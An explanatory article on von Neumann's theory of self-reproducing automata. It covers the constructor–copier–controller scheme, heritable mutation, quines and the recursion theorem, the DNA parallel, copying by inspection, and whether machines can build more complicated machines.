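# Von Neumann's self-replicating automata and the idea of machines that improve on their own copies

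## The question von Neumann asked, 1936–1948

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine that builds another machine like itself. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) worked out the first detailed theory of such machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s, after his wartime work on electronic computers. He defined an automaton only by its possible states and the rules by which it changes state and acts, not by what it is made of, so the term covers computers and, within limits, organisms. Researchers have since simulated his design, built much simpler replicators and proved theorems about what a machine can build. Other writers have argued that machines able to make slightly better copies of themselves could improve very fast.

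Von Neumann finished little of this work. He lectured on it to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in June 1948, at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena that September, and at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He began a long manuscript in the autumn of 1952 but dropped it after about a year. Arthur Burks, who had helped to design the early electronic computer ENIAC, edited the Illinois lectures, completed the manuscript and published both under von Neumann's name in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The wording of the published lectures is not always von Neumann's, because Burks worked from a bad typescript of a recording that no longer exists, rewrote much of it and summarised some passages.

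### Machine tools and organisms

In Illinois von Neumann presented the puzzle as two observations that each seem obvious but appear to conflict. Organisms produce organisms like themselves, and over long periods their descendants become more complicated. Today's species descend from ancestors so much simpler that they could not conceivably have contained a description of the later forms. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and in general a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, plus rules for assembling it. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

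He considered a way out. A gene need not describe a whole human being, because it acts only inside another human body and may supply just a few cues for choosing among alternatives. He accepted that for the growth of an individual but not for evolution, which started from simple entities in lifeless surroundings. Reproduction also mattered to him for a statistical reason. Organisms are wildly improbable arrangements of matter, and what makes their abundance less of a miracle is that a single one, in reasonable surroundings, leads to many. (This leaves the first one unexplained, as he knew.)

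Von Neumann used the word "complication" for the quantity that seems to fall when machines build other machines and rise when organisms evolve. He meant how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, and he admitted that the notion was vague. He later argued that machines below a certain threshold of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complicated ones. He thought it was better to study this in artificial machines, because nobody understood organisms well enough, whereas every rule of a machine designed on paper is written down.

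### The machines he started from

The simplest such paper machine is a finite automaton, a device with inputs, outputs and a fixed, finite number of internal states. Its present state and input together determine its next state and output. A turnstile is a finite automaton with two states, locked and open. A coin opens it, and a push locks it again. A finite automaton's memory can never grow, because its states are its only memory and their number is fixed.

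Alan Turing removed that limit in 1936. He wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it is universally valid, so he needed to define "mechanical procedure" exactly. Ferrarini recounts in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton* (2025) that Turing's model was a person calculating by hand, who sees only a finite number of symbols at a time and acts according to one of a finite set of "states of mind". A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square and follows a table that lists, for every combination of state and symbol, what to write on the square, which way to move the tape and which state to enter next.

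Turing's main construction was a single machine, U, that can do the work of all the others. For every Turing machine M, there is a string of symbols m, in effect M's table in code, such that U(m, x) = M(x) for every input x. U repeatedly looks up the entry for M's current state and symbol and records the result on its own tape. Von Neumann concluded from this that longer instructions can make up for a simpler machine. U can imitate machines far more complicated than itself, though only if it has a certain minimum complexity. Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will ever stop.

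Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts started with the parts instead of the whole. In 1943 they described an idealised neuron, either excited or quiescent, that fires after a fixed delay if at least a threshold number of its excitatory inputs are active and no inhibitory input blocks it. With two inputs, a threshold of one gives the logical operation "or" and a threshold of two gives "and". Another type, which fires unless its input is active, gives "not". Von Neumann took their main result to be that a network of such neurons can carry out any behaviour that one can state completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. With an endless tape, the network can compute whatever a Turing machine can. One of his own examples was a circuit that learns in a small way. It counts how often a signal on one line follows a signal on another, and after 256 such pairings it responds to the later signal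 alone.

Von Neumann had already used these neurons in his 1945 design for the EDVAC, a computer that was to hold its program in memory. Ferrarini shows that he specified the circuit elements as McCulloch–Pitts neurons to keep questions of radio engineering out of the way. He cautioned that McCulloch and Pitts's result does not show that brains contain such circuits, and that it is no use where nobody can supply the description. People recognise a triangle when its sides bend, when only the corners appear, or when shading replaces the lines, and each attempt to say what these cases share makes the description longer. Von Neumann suspected that the shortest full account of visual likeness might be a wiring diagram of the visual brain, which he estimated to have about two billion switching elements.

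Turing machines, networks of neurons and computers do not make anything like themselves. A Turing machine writes marks on a tape, which cannot change state on its own. A network of neurons emits pulses. A computer punches cards or magnetises wire, altering a medium that someone else has provided. To describe reproduction, von Neumann had to change the kind of output. He imagined a large container in which elementary parts float in practically unlimited supply, along with a machine made of the same parts that picks parts up, joins them and takes assemblies apart. Turing's paper *On Computable Numbers* remained the model, but according to the historical survey *From Idea to Reality*, input and output now acted on the material of the machine itself.

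### Five questions

The manuscript of 1952 gives the problem its most orderly form. There von Neumann asked:

1. Logical universality: when can a class of automata perform every logical operation that finite means allow, and can a single automaton do so with a standard attachment such as a tape?
2. Constructibility: can one automaton build another out of suitably defined raw materials, and which automata can a given one build?
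3. Universal construction: can a single automaton, again with a standard attachment, build every other?
4. Self-reproduction: can an automaton build others exactly like it, and can it perform further tasks as well, such as building some other prescribed machine?
5. Evolution: can the building of automata by automata progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones and, under some suitable definition of "efficiency", from less efficient to more efficient ones?

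Turing had settled the question of logical universality. Von Neumann expected to show that one automaton can build another, that a single automaton can build any other (universal construction), and that an automaton can reproduce itself, all within a severely restricted space as regular as a crystal. His constructions would show that such machines were possible, but not that they were the smallest or best, because the field had no way yet to measure this.

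He promised much less about evolution. He wrote that the question first needed a less ambiguous formulation, especially of what "efficiency" means. His Illinois lectures suggest why he found the word difficult. He argued there that one cannot call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying its surroundings, since a computer suited to the equations of mathematical analysis may be poorly suited to number theory, and a human who thrives on land would not survive on the sea bed. A claim that descendants are more efficient than their ancestors therefore needs a stated environment and task, and the manuscript supplies neither. It contains only a few remarks on evolution, including one that competing machines might interfere with each other and so bring natural selection into play.

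### Why he wanted a theory

Von Neumann wanted computers for problems that existing mathematics could not solve, such as turbulence and the weather, and he compared the machines of his day with the best natural example he had, the human brain. He estimated that the brain had about 10¹⁰ neurons and the largest computer about 20,000 vacuum tubes, the glass switching elements of the time. A tube worked some 5,000 times faster than a neuron, but he still reckoned that the brain could do roughly 200 times as much per hour. He thought even this figure understated the brain's advantage, because the number of possible connections among parts grows with the square of the number of parts.

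Size was hard to add, because parts fail. Suppose that a machine has N components, that each acts r times a second, and that any single error ruins the work. For the machine to run for an average time T between failures, the chance of error in each action can be no more than

p = 1 / (N × r × T).

Von Neumann took a computer with 5,000 tubes, each acting 100,000 times a second, and asked for seven hours, or about 2 × 10⁴ seconds, between failures. This requires an error probability of p = 10⁻¹³ per activation, or one error in ten trillion activations. For a brain of 10¹⁰ neurons, each firing ten times a second for sixty years, the same calculation gives 5 × 10⁻²¹. He did not believe that tubes reached even the first figure, and he doubted that neurons did. The permitted error probability falls in proportion to the number of components, so a computer with a thousand times as many tubes would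 need each tube to be a thousand times more reliable to run for the same seven hours.

Engineers dealt with faults by making the machine stop at the first sign of an error, for instance when a calculation performed twice gave different results. They then tested one half of the machine against the other, and kept halving until they found the fault. This method works for one fault at a time but fails when there are many. Von Neumann thought a living thing that relied on it would not last a millisecond. Organisms carry on through most errors, bypass damaged regions and repair what they can. He saw no prospect of building machines that did the same without a theory of how to organise very complicated systems.

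Self-reproduction fits this programme less well than reliability does. *From Idea to Reality* presents replication and evolution as von Neumann's way of arriving at machines complex enough to solve hard practical problems. Ferrarini agrees that the general theory grew out of the wish for better computers but reads the work on self-reproduction as partly a departure from it. Burks, who knew von Neumann, wrote that he did not know what had led von Neumann to the problem. He thought it plausible that the route was through computer design, and expected that understanding self-reproduction would help with self-repair. In the lectures, von Neumann gives a more theoretical reason, that no account of automata could be complete if it left out automata that produce others like themselves. The engineering motive is therefore well documented for the theory as a whole, but later writers have had to infer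 it for self-reproduction. This mixture of motives was typical of the young subject. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, placed automata theory between symbolic logic, large computers and neurophysiology, and counted self-reproduction and self-repair among its problems.

### Crystals and the choice of parts

Von Neumann remarked that a growing crystal reproduces by any naive definition, since it lays down more and more of its own pattern, yet nobody wants to count it. To exclude such trivial cases, he required that a self-reproducing system be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit, as well as make another like itself. He did not test actual crystals against this rule, and later authors proposed other criteria. The requirement shows his interest in systems that could evolve, since heritable variation is at least one of the ingredients of evolution.

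The choice of elementary parts can also spoil the problem. If the parts are too large, such as whole organisms or machines that already reproduce, the definition assumes the ability that needs explaining. If they are single atoms or molecules, the investigator gets stuck in quantum mechanics and chemistry before reaching any question of organisation. Von Neumann knew of no strict rule for finding the level in between. He compared the choice with that of axioms in geometry, where one assumes neither the theorems one hopes to prove nor facts from a far more basic field, and where two sensible people rarely settle on the same list. Any result would depend on the parts chosen. He also conceded that postulating the parts left out half the problem, possibly the more important half, namely why the working parts of organisms are the large molecules and aggregates that they are.

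Von Neumann thought ten to fifteen kinds of part would be enough. In the Princeton lectures of June 1948, which Burks reconstructed from listeners' notes and memories, he described eight. Four handle signals: one fires if either of two inputs is active, one if both are, one if the first is active and the second is not, and one simply produces signals. The others are a rigid girder, an organ that welds two parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a muscle that shrinks to nothing when a signal reaches it and returns to its full length when the signal stops. He set aside fuel and energy for later, when a battery might be added as another part to supply them.

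## A machine that builds itself from a description, 1948–1949

Von Neumann's first model of self-replication was a machine that floats among loose parts and puts them together. Burks named it the kinematic model because it covers how parts move, meet, join and separate but ignores force and energy. Von Neumann never drew a complete machine of this kind. He sketched how a few of the parts might work, and in the last Illinois lecture, in December 1949, he gave a general argument that a machine made of such parts could reproduce. The argument does not depend on the details of the parts, and he used it again for his later design based on a grid of cells.

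### Picking up and joining parts

In the June 1948 lectures, the machine floats on a surface, surrounded by an unlimited supply of the eight kinds of parts. Its memory holds a description of the machine it will build.

When a part drifts against the machine, the machine has to identify what kind of part it is. Von Neumann left only a few remarks on how it would do this. Two signal-carrying parts would stick out from the machine, and it would test whatever touched them. A signal organ transmits a test signal, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. *Theoretical Background*, a review of replication theory in a 1980 NASA study, adds that the machine throws back any part its instructions do not call for and tries again until it has the right one.

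Burks worked out how the machine would presumably join two girders. To weld point a on one girder to point b on another, it uses one muscle that links a to b and another that links a to the working end of a welding organ. Signals contract both muscles within one time unit, pulling the two points and the end of the welding organ together. A signal to the welding organ then fuses a and b one time unit later. When the muscles lengthen again, the one between the girders comes away from the joint at one end or both. Von Neumann does not seem to have explained how the machine would attach muscles to other parts or detach them.

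Von Neumann suspected such a machine would need three dimensions, or at least a surface more complicated than a plane. Burks thought a plane would probably be enough, because the later grid design needs only two dimensions.

The model leaves out fuel and also supplies the machine with ready-made parts. *Theoretical Background* treats the free supply of fairly advanced parts as a conceptual problem, because a real replicator might have to make its muscles and signal organs as well. The kinematic model therefore addresses the narrower question of whether a machine can assemble existing parts into another machine like itself.

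### Three machines and one description

Von Neumann began his argument with an imaginary machine shop that can copy anything. It examines an object, lists the parts and their connections, and builds a duplicate from the list. This is already close to self-reproduction, because the object could be the shop itself. But he thought it simpler to skip the examination and start with the description, since every known way of copying an object first produces a description and then builds the new object from it.

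Von Neumann thought exact definitions of the dozen or so kinds of part would fit on two printed pages. These definitions would provide a language for describing any machine made from them. He wanted the description to list the steps of building the machine in order, rather than the pieces and how they fit together. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, compares this to the difference between a recipe and a blueprint.

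The description is also a physical object made from the same parts. It is a chain of girders in which a short side piece at a joint stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0. A machine writes on the chain by attaching side pieces and erases by removing them. Von Neumann did not think the chain had to be straight. Looped and branching chains could also carry a code, and he attributed the preference for linear codes mainly to literary habit. He wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X.

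He then assumed two machines. The constructor A takes φ(X), gradually uses up the chain, and builds X from the parts floating nearby. The copier B takes any chain, uses it up, and produces two chains like it:

A + φ(X) → A + X

B + φ(X) → B + φ(X) + φ(X)

A chain is much easier to copy than a machine because its pieces come one after another. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to track which ones have already been listed.

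Neither A nor B makes anything more complicated than what it receives. On any reasonable view, φ(X) is as complicated as X, and two copies of a chain are no more advanced than one. Von Neumann pointed this out to show his listeners that he had not yet broken the rule that machines build only simpler things.

The third machine, the controller C, only switches the others on and handles the results. It makes B copy φ(X), then makes A build X from one of the copies. Finally, it attaches a remaining copy to X and releases the pair. X can be any machine that A can build, and von Neumann chose X = A + B + C. The table shows what exists after each step, with φ short for φ(A + B + C). It compares his version, in which B makes two copies, with a variant that Burks added, in which B makes three.

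| Step | With two copies | With three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ | (A + B + C) + φ |
| B copies the description | (A + B + C) + φ + φ | (A + B + C) + φ + φ + φ |
| A builds a machine and uses up one copy | (A + B + C), (A + B + C), φ | (A + B + C), (A + B + C), φ, φ |
| C attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose | Parent: A + B + C. Offspring: (A + B + C) + φ | Parent: (A + B + C) + φ. Offspring: (A + B + C) + φ |

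With two copies, the offspring is complete, but the parent has lost its description and cannot reproduce again. A third copy lets the parent reproduce again too. Accounts of the scheme differ on these details. In the 1952 manuscript, A builds first, and B then copies the description without destroying it. The argument works either way, as long as every machine that is to reproduce ends up with a description.

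Von Neumann argued that the scheme is not circular, even though the instructions for C refer to X and the chosen X contains C. He had defined A and B before he mentioned this particular X, and had defined C in terms that apply to every X, so he was free to choose an X that includes all three. Similarly, an engineer can design a photocopier that copies any page without considering its manual, and the photocopier will still copy the manual.

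However, the choice is valid only if A can build A + B + C. Sayama stresses in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* that this is far from trivial, because a constructor has to consist of the same parts that it works on, whereas a Turing machine can be quite unlike the symbols on its tape. In 1949 von Neumann asserted that one could design a suitable A, and that this would be laborious but no harder in principle than designing Turing's universal machine. He did not carry out the design with floating parts. The lecture establishes only that if a universal constructor made of its own kind of parts exists, building a self-reproducing machine requires little more.

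Machine A builds an object from a description and B copies a chain, while C creates nothing and only triggers, ties and cuts. None of the three reproduces itself, but the combination does. This counts against the idea that reproduction requires a special ingredient that can already reproduce.

### How one description does two jobs

A common argument against self-replicating machines is that they require an infinite regress of plans. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a plan must contain the plan. But the plan is then part of the machine, so it must include a plan of itself, and so on.

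In the 1952 manuscript, von Neumann calculated that a machine's description would be too large to fit inside the machine. For a machine that fills a rectangle of n cells in his grid, the description has to give the state of every cell, plus six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. With commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end, this takes at least 2n + 12 cells. A machine of 100 cells would need a description of at least 212 cells.

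Von Neumann solved this by having the chain φ(A + B + C) describe the three machines but not itself. The offspring still needs a chain of its own, which B makes by copying the parent's chain piece by piece, whatever the pieces mean. The chain therefore serves both as instructions for A to follow and as an object for B to copy. He singled out the copying as the essential step because B, though fixed in size, can copy a chain of any length.

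A program that prints its own text runs into the same regress. An obvious attempt is to write a print command with the program's text inside it, but that text would have to include the print command and everything inside it. The following line of Python, a common programming language, gets round this:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the quotation marks is the description, which the program stores as `s`. The last command, `print(s % s)`, uses `s` twice. Python treats the first `s` as a template, in which it replaces the code `%r` with the second `s`, in quotation marks, and the code `%%` with one percent sign. It doesn't act on any codes inside the second `s`.

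The printed line therefore starts with `s = `, continues with the whole description in quotation marks, and ends with `; print(s % s)`, which is exactly the original program. The description avoids a regress because it has only the short code `%r` where a description of itself would have to go. Programmers call such programs quines. Sayama notes that the usual method, which embeds a partial description and uses it twice, is the same as von Neumann's.

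The American logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. For anything a computer can do with the text of a program, some program does it with its own text. More exactly, let Q be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some further input. Then there is a program p that, for every input y, gives the same result as Q(p, y). If Q prints the program text it receives, p is a quine. If Q counts the characters, p prints its own length. Sayama recounts that theorists in the 1960s used the theorem to prove that self-printing programs exist. The theorem shows that a program can have access to a full description of itself without contradiction.

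The theorem concerns texts and computations, so it does not show that one can build a physical replicator. Sayama adds that a quine stops once it has printed its text, which does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas a constructor's product is as active as its parent and starts building in turn. He compares the resulting line of descendants to a step in Turing's original proof about machines that never stop, where a machine has to work out its own behaviour, which includes working out its own behaviour, and so on. He suggests that one could regard a reproducing organism as an endless attempt to solve Turing's problem. The likeness is mainly one of form, because each parent finishes its offspring, whereas Turing's machine never finishes that step.

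### Which changes are inherited

A machine that makes only copies of itself is not much use, so von Neumann added a further machine, D, which can be anything that A is able to build. With R short for the three machines A + B + C, a description that also covers D gives:

R + φ(R + D) → (R + D) + φ(R + D)

The first parent may lack a D, but its offspring has one and passes it on. Von Neumann compared this with ordinary organisms, which make other things as well as more organisms. In the 1952 manuscript he likened it to a gene, which reproduces and also causes a particular enzyme to be produced.

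He then asked what happens after a mutation, meaning a random change to one element anywhere in the system. The effect depends on where the change occurs. Small changes to the Python program behave in much the same way.

If the change falls in A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce completely. For example, C might not start A and B at the right time, or might not tie the description to the new machine. Von Neumann called such a mutation lethal. In the program, this corresponds to misspelling the final `print` as `pront`, which makes the program stop with an error and print nothing.

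If the change falls in the description of A, B or C, the parent works normally and builds what the altered description specifies, so the offspring is defective and usually sterile. If `pront` appears inside the quotation marks instead, the program runs and prints a new program that has the misspelling in both places and fails when run.

If the change falls in the description of D, it is inherited. The parent builds an altered machine, D′, and copies the altered description too:

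(R + D) + φ(R + D′) → (R + D′) + φ(R + D′)

The offspring reproduces just as well as its parent did, and all its descendants have D′. To imitate this, one can add `# hello` to the end of the text inside the quotation marks. Python ignores whatever follows a `#` sign, so the addition does no harm. The program prints a version with `# hello` both inside and outside the quotation marks, which then prints exact copies of itself.

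If D changes but the description doesn't, the change disappears in the next generation, because A builds the offspring from the description. Likewise, if `# hello` is added at the end of the program, outside the quotation marks, the program doesn't print it. Rocha (2025) writes in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* that, in general, only changes in the description are heritable and therefore matter for evolution.

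Von Neumann concluded that a random mutation would most probably be lethal but could be harmless and heritable. The system therefore meets the condition he had set to exclude crystals. Taylor explains that the separate description helps because it confines the instructions for reproduction to one stretch of the chain and leaves another stretch, for D, that can vary without putting reproduction at risk. If the chain lists the steps of building, a change to an early step can alter the product drastically, while a change to a late step alters it slightly.

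However, the design tolerates mutations but does not produce them. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) point out in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that von Neumann's worked example contains no source of variation, so the random changes must come from outside. The mutation of D does not settle whether such changes could ever add up to greater complexity.

### The comparison with DNA

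Von Neumann drew the biological parallel himself at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948. He said that the description acts roughly like a gene, that the copier performs the fundamental act of reproduction by duplicating the genetic material, and that random changes to the description resemble mutations. The talk appeared in print in 1951. Oswald Avery and his colleagues had identified DNA as the carrier of heredity in 1944, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish its structure until 1953.

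Later discoveries about cells fit the scheme well. A cell copies a stretch of its DNA into RNA, a related molecule, and structures called ribosomes act as A, following the RNA to assemble proteins. Enzymes called polymerases duplicate the DNA regardless of what it encodes, as B does with its chain. The DNA also contains the instructions for building the ribosomes and polymerases themselves.

Viruses illustrate the generality of A, von Neumann's constructor, which builds whatever its description specifies. A virus brings genetic instructions into a cell but has no machinery to carry them out. *Theoretical Background* describes how the cell follows these instructions as it would its own, making virus particles until it bursts.

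The South African biologist Sydney Brenner, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002, thought that von Neumann had understood the logic of heredity before biologists did. He contrasted him with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whose book *What Is Life?* (1944) described chromosomes as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". Brenner, in *Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right*, part of an interview recorded in 1994, called this a fundamental error. Chromosomes contain a description of the means to carry out the plan, he said, but not the means themselves. Von Neumann had kept the two apart. (Chromosomes do contain proteins as well as DNA, so Schrödinger's phrase is less plainly wrong about whole chromosomes than about DNA alone.)

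Brenner did not claim that von Neumann had influenced the discovery. In another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication*, he remarked that a historian who had only the published documents would conclude that Watson and Crick depended on von Neumann, but neither side knew of the other's work. Brenner noted that the chemist Linus Pauling attended the Hixon Symposium and must have heard the talk, but did not connect it with DNA either. Brenner had read the published talk in early 1952 and saw the connection only when he saw the model of DNA. According to Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, he believed that the talk had no impact on biologists because their background was so different from that of mathematicians. This is one scientist's memory of events four decades earlier, but he was close to the people involved.

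Von Neumann's machine and the cell both divide the work between machinery and a description, but the parallel is looser in other respects. Von Neumann's machine builds a complete second machine beside itself, whereas a cell makes more of its machinery, duplicates its DNA, and then splits both between two halves. Genes can also leave out a great deal because, as Rocha explains, a gene specifies only the order of the units in a protein, and the chain folds into a working shape without further instructions. Even so, Rocha thinks that no other theory captures so well what cells do. He attributes the fragility of the computer versions to the rigid languages they are written in, and argues that redundancy in the code could make them sturdier.

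### Copying by inspection

The machine shop that copies any object would need no stored description, because it could examine itself and build a copy from what it found. Von Neumann sketched two mechanisms of reproduction, self-examination and building from a description, and Sayama and Nehaniv credit him with both. He worked out a design only for building from a description, and by 1952 he had come to doubt that self-examination would work.

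In 1949 von Neumann's objection to copying a machine by inspecting it was practical, because its parts are hard to check off one by one. He gave a deeper reason in the 1952 manuscript. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. In an active machine the stimulus might spread and change other parts before the copier reaches them, so the copier would no longer have the original to copy. A description made of a chain of passive elements doesn't change while a machine reads it. Taylor observes that copying the chain is itself a simple kind of self-inspection, but von Neumann's method limits inspection to the one component that it doesn't disturb. The biologist C. H. Waddington saw a similar problem for living things, which need both a store too unreactive to go wrong and something active enough to deal with the environment.

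Von Neumann also thought it "very likely" that direct copying would run into a logical contradiction like Richard's paradox. The paradox starts with a list of all the English expressions that assign either 0 or 1 to every whole number. A new assignment is then defined that gives each number n the opposite of what the nth expression gives it. This definition is in English, so it must be on the list. But it differs from the first expression at the number 1, from the second at the number 2, and so on, so it cannot be on the list.

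He did not explain how this would apply to copying. He had planned a footnote on Turing, and Burks guessed that he was thinking of Turing's proof that no machine can determine for every other machine whether it will stop, which has the same form as the paradox. But that proof is about predicting what machines will do. Listing a machine's parts requires no such prediction, so it is not obvious that a contradiction arises.

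Later work supports this more relaxed view. *Theoretical Background* recounts that C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher, writing from 1963 onwards, designed a machine that writes its own description instead of starting with a complete one in its memory. A built-in circuit writes a description of everything except itself. The circuit is so simple that the machine can infer the circuit's structure from that partial description and then complete the description.

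Richard Laing went further in a series of papers between 1975 and 1979, among them a 1977 paper on reproduction by self-inspection. His machine starts with no description of itself at all. It consists of a special constructor, a general constructor, a destroyer and, if desired, some extra cargo. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out the steps of one version:

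1. The special constructor builds four helpers: an analyser, an inferrer, another general constructor and another destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies the parts of the original machine. The inferrer uses this information to make the helper constructor build an emitter.
3. The emitter writes a description of the original machine.
4. The helper destroyer removes the emitter, and the original destroyer then removes all four helpers.
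5. The original general constructor builds a duplicate of the whole machine from the description.
6. The original destroyer removes the description.

In another version, the machine acts on each piece of information as it arrives and never stores a full description. To address the worry about disturbance, Laing explored pairs of machines in which one stays passive, or becomes passive on a signal, while the other examines it. If an inspecting arm altered a part, it could restore it afterwards.

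Laing's designs show that copying by inspection involves no contradiction, but they require a different environment from von Neumann's grid, where a machine cannot identify the state of an arbitrary cell it encounters. Laing had to assume that machines can recognise every kind of part and can reach all of another machine's structure without dismantling it.

A machine that copies itself by inspection also passes on any alteration it has acquired, because its offspring resemble it as it is at the time of copying. In von Neumann's design, a change to the machine's body is not inherited unless the description changes too. In the 1952 manuscript he considered devices that would rewrite a machine's description in response to its experience, but he did not design any. Freitas and Merkle report that Peter Silcox saw a danger in copying by inspection. Random damage might disable a part meant to prevent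 evolution, and the machine would then copy the damage. Freitas and Merkle therefore recommend spreading such controls through the machine, so that offspring without them do not work at all.

Physical machines pose a further problem, because sensors have to reach the parts. Freitas and Merkle quote an objection by the engineer George Friedman. He thought inspection might be practical in a cellular automaton, or where a machine need only read part numbers, but he could not see how sensors would get inside a machine built from vast numbers of molecules. Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian demonstrated inspection on a small scale with a transistor circuit mounted on LEGO bricks. The circuit received information about its own layout, then directed a robotic system to assemble a replica. The robotic system was outside equipment and was not copied.

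*Theoretical Background* recommends a stored program as the central method for real replicating machines because the alternatives are mostly more complicated. The recommendation carries some weight, since Freitas and Merkle credit Laing with a major portion of that review. Inspection is still useful, because a machine that can examine itself could compare its present structure with its stored description, find differences, and sometimes repair the fault. For evolution, Taylor sees the same advantage in a stored description as in the treatment of D. Machines that copy themselves by inspection generally lack a region that can change without risking their ability to reproduce.

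## Can a machine build something more complicated than itself? 1949–1953

A machine that passes changes on to its offspring can at least begin to evolve. Von Neumann also wanted to know whether such machines could become more complicated over the generations. Near the start of the fifth Illinois lecture, before introducing A, B and C, he said that above a certain size, the building of machines by machines can become "explosive". His answer there went further than his 1948 talk or his 1952 manuscript.

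### The argument in the fifth lecture

Von Neumann reasoned in five steps, starting from the puzzle of organisms and machine tools:

1. Organisms have become more elaborate, so some things in nature can produce things more complicated than themselves.
2. A builder must contain a description of its product, so complication should fall with each generation.
3. One can nevertheless describe machines, made of known parts and obeying known rules, that reproduce themselves. Complication therefore need not fall, and a less complicated object can even produce a more complicated one.
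4. There must then be a minimum level of complication. Machines below it make only simpler machines, while machines above it can make others of equal or higher complexity.
5. Above this level, if the building is "properly arranged", each machine can produce others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

Von Neumann had been more cautious at the Hixon Symposium in 1948. In that talk, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he said that complication is "probably degenerative" at its lower levels and can become "self-supporting and even increasing" higher up. He added that above the minimum level the tendency to degenerate is no longer universal. A large machine may still produce only simpler things, as a car factory does however big it gets. Size alone is therefore not enough, and much depends on whether the construction is properly arranged.

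"Critical size" and "explosive" also describe nuclear chain reactions, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb during the war. In a small lump of uranium, each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, so the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, it causes more than one, and the reaction grows. Von Neumann did not draw this comparison in the passage, but it fairly illustrates the kind of threshold he had in mind. Unlike physicists, who could count neutrons, he had no agreed quantity to count.

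The evidence from organisms is too weak to support the conclusion. In 1948 von Neumann wrote that organisms descend "indirectly" from less complex ones, and the qualification matters because the increase in complexity appears only over very long periods. Offspring are not noticeably more complicated than their parents, and many lines of descent, such as those of bacteria, have stayed simple. Evolution shows that some lines of replicators can become more complicated over an enormous number of generations, but not that each generation can outdo the last, which is what the explosive passage describes.

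Von Neumann always accepted that a builder needs a description of its product, but he rejected the conclusion that the product must be simpler than the builder. His self-replicating machine shows that a machine can build something as complicated as itself, since its offspring has the same machinery and the same chain. A separate argument is needed to show that a machine can build something more complicated than itself.

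### Where extra complication comes from

In one sense, it is easy to defend the claim that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. The constructor A builds whatever its chain of instructions describes, including machines much larger than A, but the added complexity comes from the instructions. Von Neumann told the Hixon audience that they need not worry about A building something larger than itself, because a larger product needs larger instructions, presumably larger than the product itself.

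An example with small, invented numbers shows what happens over several generations. In this example, R, which again stands for A + B + C, the machinery of reproduction, has 1,000 parts. D, the further machine that R carries along, has 5,000. The chain uses ten links to describe each part, so φ(R + D) has 60,000 links. If the first parent has no D, it consists of R and the chain, or 61,000 pieces. Its offspring consists of R, D and the chain, or 66,000 pieces.

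The offspring is larger than the parent, but the growth stops there because the next generation also has 66,000 pieces. Somebody also had to write a description of a D that no earlier machine contained. An engineer who keeps supplying longer descriptions will get more complicated products, but the engineer is designing them, not the machine. The method is still useful for manufacturing, and *From Idea to Reality* traces the idea of a self-reproducing machine that serves as a general-purpose factory to von Neumann's work.

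Without an engineer, the line can keep growing more complicated only if the description itself becomes longer or better. The only source of change in the lecture is a random alteration of one element, and the earlier cases showed that such an alteration is likely to pass down the line only if it occurs in the description of D.

If every link of the chain is equally likely to change, the chance that a mutation hits the description of D equals that description's share of the chain. This chance is five in six in the example above, but it would be one in eleven if D had only 100 parts. Von Neumann's judgement that a random mutation is most probably lethal fits best a machine that carries little besides its reproductive machinery, because a larger D makes a harmless mutation more likely.

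A harmless change does not necessarily make a machine more complicated. Altering a link switches it between 0 and 1 without lengthening the chain. Such changes could make the chain describe a larger machine, for instance by changing an instruction to repeat a step 10 times to 90 times, but the larger machine might be no more capable. A chain of n links has only 2ⁿ possible forms, so a line of machines confined to n links can describe at most 2ⁿ different machines (1,024 for ten links), however long the line runs. Complication can therefore grow without limit only if the chain can get longer, perhaps through a fault that makes B copy a section twice. Von Neumann did not discuss such faults.

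The lecture also gives no reason why better versions of D should spread. D is a by-product, and R builds and copies in the same way whether or not D is useful. The machines need no fuel and have an unlimited supply of parts. A line with an excellent D therefore leaves no more descendants than a line with a broken one. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, describes this as a gap between potential and drive. Von Neumann considered a system that could evolve greater complexity, but did not explain what within the system would push it that way.

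### The minimum number of parts

Von Neumann said that nobody knew what complication was or how to measure it. He still expected to find a threshold, even with the crudest measure, the number of elementary parts. For machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was "in the millions", but said that he had no good estimate and that working one out would be laborious.

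Measuring complication by counting parts conflicts with some of von Neumann's own judgements. By that measure, the copier B doubles complication when it turns one chain into two, which he had denied. A growing crystal adds parts too. If crystals counted as self-reproducing, they would refute the threshold, because they repeat their pattern without loss and are far simpler than a machine with millions of parts. The threshold therefore depends on his rule that a self-reproducing system must be capable of heritable change. It also depends on the choice of parts, as he acknowledged.

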